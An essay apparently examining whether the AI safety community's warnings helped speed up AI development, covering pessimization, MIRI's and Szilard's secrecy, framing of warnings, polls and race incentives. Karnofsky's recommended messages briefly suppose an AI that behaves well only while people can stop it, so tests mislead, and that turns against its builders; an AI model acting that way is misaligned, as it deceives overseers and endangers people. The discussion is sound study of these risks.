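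People disagree about the value of a year at least as much as about the number of years. Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to think AGI is coming soon, but if it were, he would rather have it sooner, because he thinks American institutions are becoming less competent. A LessWrong reader replied that most people who want more time want it for technical research, which accumulates whatever happens to the government. Another participant in that discussion guessed that a century spent building the field would give perhaps a 25 percent chance of solving alignment. If the chance rose evenly, each year would add a quarter of a percentage point, so careful leaders who lowered the risk by five points would be worth 20 years. Research rarely progresses that evenly, but the break-even point depends on guesses like this one.

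The warnings also led most of the people now working on the problem to take it up. One of the people who revived LessWrong in 2017 said it was not obvious they would trade the site's whole history for five more years, and guessed that without its writers, people would have put about a hundredth as much effort into alignment. Habryka himself has argued that anyone who blames the community for the AI companies must also credit it with the movement that now opposes them. He thinks it plausible, but not obvious, that the community's efforts to recruit and support people have done much more harm than good.

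### Pessimization

Ngo calls it pessimization when a group brings about the opposite of its stated goal. Familiar examples include communists who overthrew a ruling class and created a more tyrannical one, and environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power helped keep coal plants open. Ngo thinks the safety community is another example because it wanted to make AI safer but ended up doing much of the work that made AI more powerful.

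Ngo treats the history mainly as evidence about whom to trust next time. He is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they want "can't be trusted with great power", and that communities that fail to hold them to account can't be either.

In 2025 a critic on LessWrong replied that pessimization was just another name for ordinary failure, and gave several explanations for it. Activists gather around problems that are getting worse, so they are often nearby when things go wrong, as doctors are often near sick people. In some fields one big mistake can undo a lot of good work. Once a cause becomes popular, opportunists use its name for their own purposes. In the case of AI, the critic also blamed warnings that people had only partly heard.

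The critic also accused Ngo of comparing real movements with an imaginary one that never makes mistakes. A campaign against an oil refinery on a wetland, for example, may need the help of people who will later oppose solar farms, and it might lose without them or regret accepting them. The critic preferred to compare a movement with whatever would probably have taken its place. By that standard, the critic thought the AI safety community had done well, because without it there would have been optimistic futurists who might not have noticed the danger at all. Finally, in the critic's view, the word could become an easy insult, because it can be applied to anyone who is trying to do something difficult and failing.

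Ngo agreed that the word "pessimization" could be used to demoralise people, but he thought that separate failures could still share a pattern worth naming. He compared it with "Moloch", Scott Alexander's name for situations in which competition produces a result nobody wants, even though each case also has its own ordinary causes. Ngo hoped to describe the mechanisms more exactly, and said that failing to do so should count against the idea. He wanted people to respond by cultivating virtues such as honesty and courage rather than accuse each other of pessimizing. The critic was more persuaded by the claim that small mistakes badly hurt movements with determined opponents, and that there may be a common remedy.

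Readers of Ngo's history of alignment research resumed the argument in 2026. One said that a group has pessimized a goal only if it left things worse than if it had done nothing. By that standard, the reader thought, the community had not pessimized alignment, since researchers know more about how to align today's models than they would have without it. Another reader compared the community with what it could easily have done instead, such as staying out of the AI companies and putting everyone to work on safety, and by that standard it looks much worse.

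The critics have the stronger argument about the word "opposite". Saying that the community achieved the opposite of its goal requires knowing what would have happened without it, which Ngo himself thinks nobody can work out reliably. His complaint about self-deception doesn't depend on this. If researchers kept finding new reasons for the same plans to build stronger models, that is a bad sign even if the models turn out to do more good than harm.

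### Evidence that would narrow the range

Some of the uncertainty will always remain, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed in the 2010s without LessWrong. But people could learn more about particular causal links. For example, DeepMind's founders could say which other investors they approached in 2010, how those investors responded, and what they planned to do if Thiel refused. If they had other offers, his investment mattered much less than Torres suggests.

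Landau-Taylor says that the community supplied a substantial fraction of the leading companies' best researchers, but he gives no figure. Somebody could take the most important papers and look into how each researcher who worked on them came to AI, and what job they would have taken otherwise. Records from the time, such as emails and applications, would be better evidence than memories, since people who now regret their work may exaggerate its importance and people who are proud of it may play down the harm.

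Measuring how far behind other groups were would also help. If a team with no links to the safety community was about to train a model like GPT-3 when OpenAI published its results in 2020, the community probably sped AI up by only months. Teams that started afterwards are much weaker evidence, because they already knew that such a model worked. The most useful documents are probably in Google's files, which might show whether anyone there had asked for the money to train a model that large before 2020 and, if so, why the company said no.

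## Could the warning have been put in a way that prevented this?

The people who warned about superintelligence could instead have kept quiet, described AI as an ordinary engineering problem, begun with the reasons its builders might lose control of it, or demanded a ban. People did try each of these, but usually after DeepMind and OpenAI were founded, or with a different audience. Better wording might have changed how some officials and much of the public reacted, but there is little sign that it would have stopped the founders. Decisions about money and introductions seem to have mattered more.

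### Keeping quiet

The science-fiction writers Vernor Vinge and Marc Stiegler did not write some stories because they were afraid somebody would imitate the stories. Nobody can tell whether this prevented anything, since the public never saw the ideas. Vinge did publish his essay on the Singularity.

MIRI also kept quiet about its research, though not about the danger. In November 2018 it announced that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually because publication would make AI safer. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published under the name of its director, Nate Soares, explains the policy with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic carries an upper and a lower bound through every calculation. It makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory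 can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of methods that can. Soares couldn't predict which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble. He also reported that researchers thought more freely in private, because in public they avoided ideas that might turn out to be dangerous.

He expected secrecy to make recruiting, getting outside criticism and raising money harder. MIRI still raised money, at least at first. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and didn't hold a formal fundraiser. But in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares writes that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that he didn't know whether to blame the researchers, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. Secrecy may have contributed, since outsiders couldn't point out mistakes.

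Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's policy of withholding research would at least generate data about what happens when a research group stops publishing. It has generated very little, because nobody outside MIRI can see what it withheld. The policy also came too late to keep the idea of superintelligence from ambitious readers, because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been on sale since 2014.

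Saying nothing about the danger itself would have been much worse. In Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a world where nobody had tried to raise awareness of AI risk, and expects that almost nobody there would be working to reduce it. That world might have more time before dangerous AI arrives, but he thinks it would be worse off on balance.

### Szilard's secret

The physicist Leo Szilard tried much harder to keep a dangerous idea quiet. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructs his campaign from letters and interviews. Szilard began thinking in 1933 about how a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among themselves, though he expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't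 work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected he wanted to make money from his patent.

Szilard heard about the discovery of uranium fission in January 1939, which made the danger much more real. A chain reaction is possible only if each splitting nucleus releases more than one neutron on average, so Szilard wanted to keep that number secret. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question, that he might send a cable later if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

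Szilard then nearly succeeded. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority of his colleagues and agreed to delay Columbia's papers. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and the editor of the main American journal joined in, as did Niels Bohr, who doubted that secrecy was possible. But in April Joliot's group replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because a press release had already reported American work on neutrons. Szilard explained that the release concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot published anyway. His group put the number of neutrons at three or four per fission (the true value is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments about uranium.

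The wording of the request and the choice of who sent it may both have mattered. The French thought the pact was a private venture by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Fermi did write to Joliot two days after Szilard's letter, but only to say that he was working on fission too, so the French had good reason to think he would publish first. They also needed results to raise money for nuclear power, and Joliot disapproved of secrecy in principle, so a better letter might have failed as well.

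Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Columbia to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper that in effect explained how to make plutonium. That summer another physicist, Gregory Breit, persuaded journals without the government's help to send him papers on fission before printing them.

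Katja Grace studied the episode for MIRI to see what it could teach people worried about AI. She concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German bomb project, though this may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

Szilard was hiding specific measurements that only a few laboratories could make, and nearly all the important American papers passed through one editor's office. But the idea that machines might surpass their makers had been in print for decades, and people could think of it without a laboratory. OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which the company held back for about six months, is a closer match to Szilard's measurements.

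Four months after Joliot refused, Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a German bomb. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, eventually led to the Manhattan Project, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*. But Grace found that although the letter prompted Roosevelt's government to set up a committee, the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration. Szilard had understood the danger earlier than anyone else, and he still urged his own side on once secrecy had failed and a worse government might get the bomb first.

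Ord (2022) advises people interested in AI to treat the history of the bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not as a map. An important difference is that an American bomb would not turn on the Americans who built it, so building first made some sense for Szilard even if he was right about everything.

### Calling it faulty software

In January 2014, about six months before *Superintelligence* came out, Luke Muehlhauser asked Jacob Steinhardt how to interest academics in AI safety. Muehlhauser then ran MIRI, and Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript of their conversation before releasing it, so the words are not always the speakers' own.

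Steinhardt said he would begin with the harm that badly engineered systems do. He would then point out that people rely more and more on machines that act on their own, and conclude that somebody must work out how to avoid unacceptable errors. He thought MIRI could make this case without persuading anyone that AGI would transform the planet. He didn't accept all of MIRI's views, but he thought the problem was very important.

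Muehlhauser had already written a draft along these lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He said some people disliked the approach because they thought it would lead researchers to work on things that were "barely valuable at all". He partly shared this worry. Engineers can repeatedly test, switch off and adjust a self-driving car, but a self-improving AGI might be too capable to allow that. He had also learned from MIRI's workshops that people who treated its questions as interesting puzzles could work all day on something very close to the problem without helping to solve it.

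This language would probably have interested would-be founders the least, because it leaves out the claim that AI will be powerful, which is what makes being first to build it attractive. But it also leaves out most of the case for restraint, since companies usually just fix faulty software and sell the next version.

Steinhardt helped put something like it into practice. In 2016 he, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and two others wrote a paper about accidents in machine learning, with a cleaning robot as its main example. Amodei, Christiano and Schulman later played large parts in developing GPT-3, RLHF and ChatGPT. The paper's mild wording can hardly have led to that work, since Amodei and Christiano already knew the fuller argument, but it didn't prevent the work either.

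In the same conversation, Steinhardt complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing was better at "evangelizing for a particular view" than at being clear, and Muehlhauser added that it was more exciting and fun to read (MIRI, 2014). That excitement had brought many people to LessWrong. Less exciting writing might have attracted fewer founders, but probably also fewer of the people who now work on safety.

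### Explaining why the builders are in danger

Karnofsky thinks people choose competition over caution because they grasp AI's power sooner than its danger. In a Cold Takes post, he explains this view and suggests what to tell them. He is wary of saying only that powerful AI may come soon. He is also wary of calling AI dangerous without explaining how, because people tend to hear "dangerous" as "powerful and important". Someone who doesn't know what the danger is may also decide too early that it has passed.

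He would rather people heard these messages:

- AI could turn against all humans, including the people who built it, and there are specific reasons why it might.
- An AI system could behave well only while people are able to stop it, so reassuring tests may be misleading.
- Companies should show that a powerful system is safe before they release it.
- Research on alignment is good for the world and interesting to do.
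- Companies may need to act in unusual ways instead of simply following commercial incentives.
- The world isn't ready for this.

The message about the builders applies most directly to racing. Karnofsky hopes that people who understand it will see "a case for moving slowly and working together".

A company could easily use some of his other messages selectively. Anthropic agreed that alignment research was valuable, and built stronger models to do that research on. A rule that companies must prove a model is safe before releasing it still lets them train whatever they like in private.

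Karnofsky called his series of essays "The Most Important Century" partly because he expected a period as long as a century to be less exciting to the people he worried about most. He wrote about AI with dangerous aims before he wrote about how soon AI might arrive, and he ended with an essay against being too eager to act. He accepted invitations to podcasts but didn't ask for any. He doesn't claim to have got the balance right. His method is slow because he wants listeners who could defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. To reach that point, he recommends repeated conversations with people who already know the speaker, rather than posts that go viral.

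In October 2013, Amodei, Karnofsky and Steinhardt questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about MIRI's plans. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records Yudkowsky explaining that when a system modifies itself, one error can twist its future purpose. Amodei said, "Right, clearly." Yudkowsky also explained why a system that had worked ten thousand times in simulations might fail in the real world. But Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody could see exactly how its vision worked. He had heard the reasons from their best-known advocate, and six years later he was pushing OpenAI to build GPT-3.

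### "Shut it down"

In a March 2023 essay for Time magazine, Yudkowsky wrote that if anybody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die shortly afterwards. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it.

The title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point. "Anyone" includes the reader's own company and country, and "everyone" includes the builder, so a person who believes the title has no reason to want to be first. A general warning that AI is dangerous is much easier to turn into an argument for a race. A reader who wants to build superintelligence has to say that the title is false, as the founders of Mechanize did.

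In 2018, MIRI left outreach to other groups, but it has since taken up the message itself. MIRI (2024) says it aims to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In an earlier statement, MIRI (2024) explained that ChatGPT had made many more people willing to discuss extinction.

The demand for a ban has won some converts. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore, says he knew nothing about AI before he came across the Time essay. He now runs a nonprofit that campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* tells his story and reports that Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. But a protest outside Anthropic's office the next month drew at most a couple of hundred people.

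It has also had drawbacks. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and had posted in the online forum of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. One man's alleged crime is poor evidence about the effects of a message that many people have heard, though it seems very unlikely that anyone would attack a house over "Trustworthy autonomous programs".

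The Time essay came more than seven years after OpenAI opened, so it isn't evidence of what an early demand for a ban would have done. The closest thing to an early test is Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about his change of mind, which did not persuade Shane Legg to wait.

### Testing the words on the public

Most Americans like the idea of leading the world in AI, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, and only 22 percent of the 3,488 adults whom Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in June called it not too important or not at all important. But when Change Research made voters choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The firm had found a similar majority among 2,299 voters in March 2025, when it asked about American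 companies becoming less competitive. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes another poll with a similar result, but a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI rules paid for it.

Many people seem to want both a lead in AI and strict rules for it until somebody points out that the two may conflict. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an early experiment that supports this. In 2018, researchers gave Americans short articles about an AI arms race with China. One argued for staying ahead, another warned of a catastrophic war, and another combined that warning with an appeal to common humanity. Only the warning about war on its own clearly lowered support for spending more on military AI. Many people favoured both more military AI and more cooperation with China, so the researchers concluded that a warning has to explain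 why the two conflict.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which reports a survey in nine countries, gives some support to Karnofsky's fear that people hear "dangerous" as "important". The paper predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would be less willing to support its military use, but found that they were more willing. One explanation it offers is that people who call AI risky may simply mean that it is consequential. The survey measured opinions people already held, so it doesn't show that warnings make anyone want military AI. But it is a bad sign for campaigners who hope that general alarm will produce restraint.

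Extinction warnings don't seem to distract people from the harms AI is already doing, as critics have long complained they do. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people remained very concerned about current problems even after dramatic warnings (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Praise for AI may do more to weaken caution. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which those who read about AI's benefits for the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies.

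None of these studies tests whether people who are told "AI could kill whoever builds it" differ from people who are told "AI is dangerous" on whether their country should race. That comparison would directly test Karnofsky's main recommendation and would be inexpensive.

Nearly all of this evidence is about the general public, but the companies and policies in dispute depended on a few founders, investors and officials. Two smaller studies included people who knew the subject well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book at Harvard last March, where 89 people answered the same questions before and afterwards. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent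 raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the size of the increase can't be generalized much to other people.

The other study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), gave AI experts short readings on safety. They liked a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best. The experts became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Both studies suggest that a well-chosen text has much more effect on newcomers than on people who have already made up their minds. Legg was not a newcomer, since he had been following the argument for about ten years before he and Demis Hassabis sought funding.

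### Would the incentives have won anyway?

The best argument against focusing so much on wording is that powerful AI offers money, fame and military advantage to whoever gets it first, however anyone describes the danger. After ChatGPT, people could see that AI was worth building without reading Bostrom. Companies also had good reason to choose the wording that suited them. Transformer, for example, says the story about a race with China "serves them".

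But people act on the incentives they think they have, which depend on what they believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a model of competing countries to argue that a moratorium can serve their own interests if they think uncontrolled AI would cost them enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally matched countries each value winning the race at 10, losing it at 0 and a joint halt at 4. If there is no danger, racing is worth 5 on average, so they race. Now suppose each believes that there is a chance *p* of a disaster that would cost it 100. Racing is then worth

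5 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*,

which is less than 4 once *p* is above about 1 percent. A warning that convinced both governments of even this small risk would make them prefer a joint halt, as long as each could check that the other was keeping to it. This works only if the disaster threatens the winner as well.

Different wording also had a better chance of working in the early years, when the audience was tiny and the fortunes to be made from AI were still hypothetical. Only five people took part in the October 2013 meeting, including Amodei, who later founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky, whose foundation later funded OpenAI. In a group that small, changing one person's mind could have made a real difference.

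This is a fair reply, but Legg, Altman and Amodei had all understood the danger, so it supports choosing the audience carefully more than choosing the words carefully. At the 2013 meeting, Karnofsky asked whether MIRI was talking to the community that mattered most. Yudkowsky answered that he was gathering people to do research, not to influence others. He doesn't seem to have considered that some of his listeners might go on to run the projects he feared.

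### Choosing whom to help

Refusing to fund a company does the most good when nobody else would fund it. Open Philanthropy's $30 million probably made little difference to whether OpenAI survived, because the company soon needed billions. Without the grant, OpenAI would have had somewhat less respectability, and Karnofsky would not have had his seat on the board. DeepMind had far fewer potential funders in 2010, when hardly any investor took AGI seriously.

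Yudkowsky could also have declined to introduce Legg and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, and an introduction is even easier to withhold than money. He would not have needed hindsight, because Legg had already disagreed with him in public about waiting. But Yudkowsky's institute did not yet oppose building AGI, and he would first have had to change his mind about whether anyone should build it.

The safety community could also have criticised its friends sooner. Transformer quotes a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent safety experts were asked what the community had got wrong. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. Richard Ngo said that the community relied too heavily on fundraising and backroom deals, which made it hard for outsiders to trust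 its motives.

Researchers who openly criticise an AI company may lose access to its models and influence over its plans, and some of the best safety work has needed both. Building a popular movement would go further, and the commentator Anton Leicht worries that such a movement could drop the issue of extinction for more popular causes, such as opposition to data centres, and waste the experts' credibility. Alex McCoy, who works for the campaign group Humans First, answers that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that the people who take part will shape them.

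Critics of OpenAI had the most to gain from speaking early. Yudkowsky's complaint about its launch dates from 2021, more than five years later. In 2015 OpenAI was a new nonprofit trying to win researchers away from Google by promising to benefit everyone. Such a complaint at that time, from one of the best-known writers on AI risk, might have dissuaded some of them from joining.
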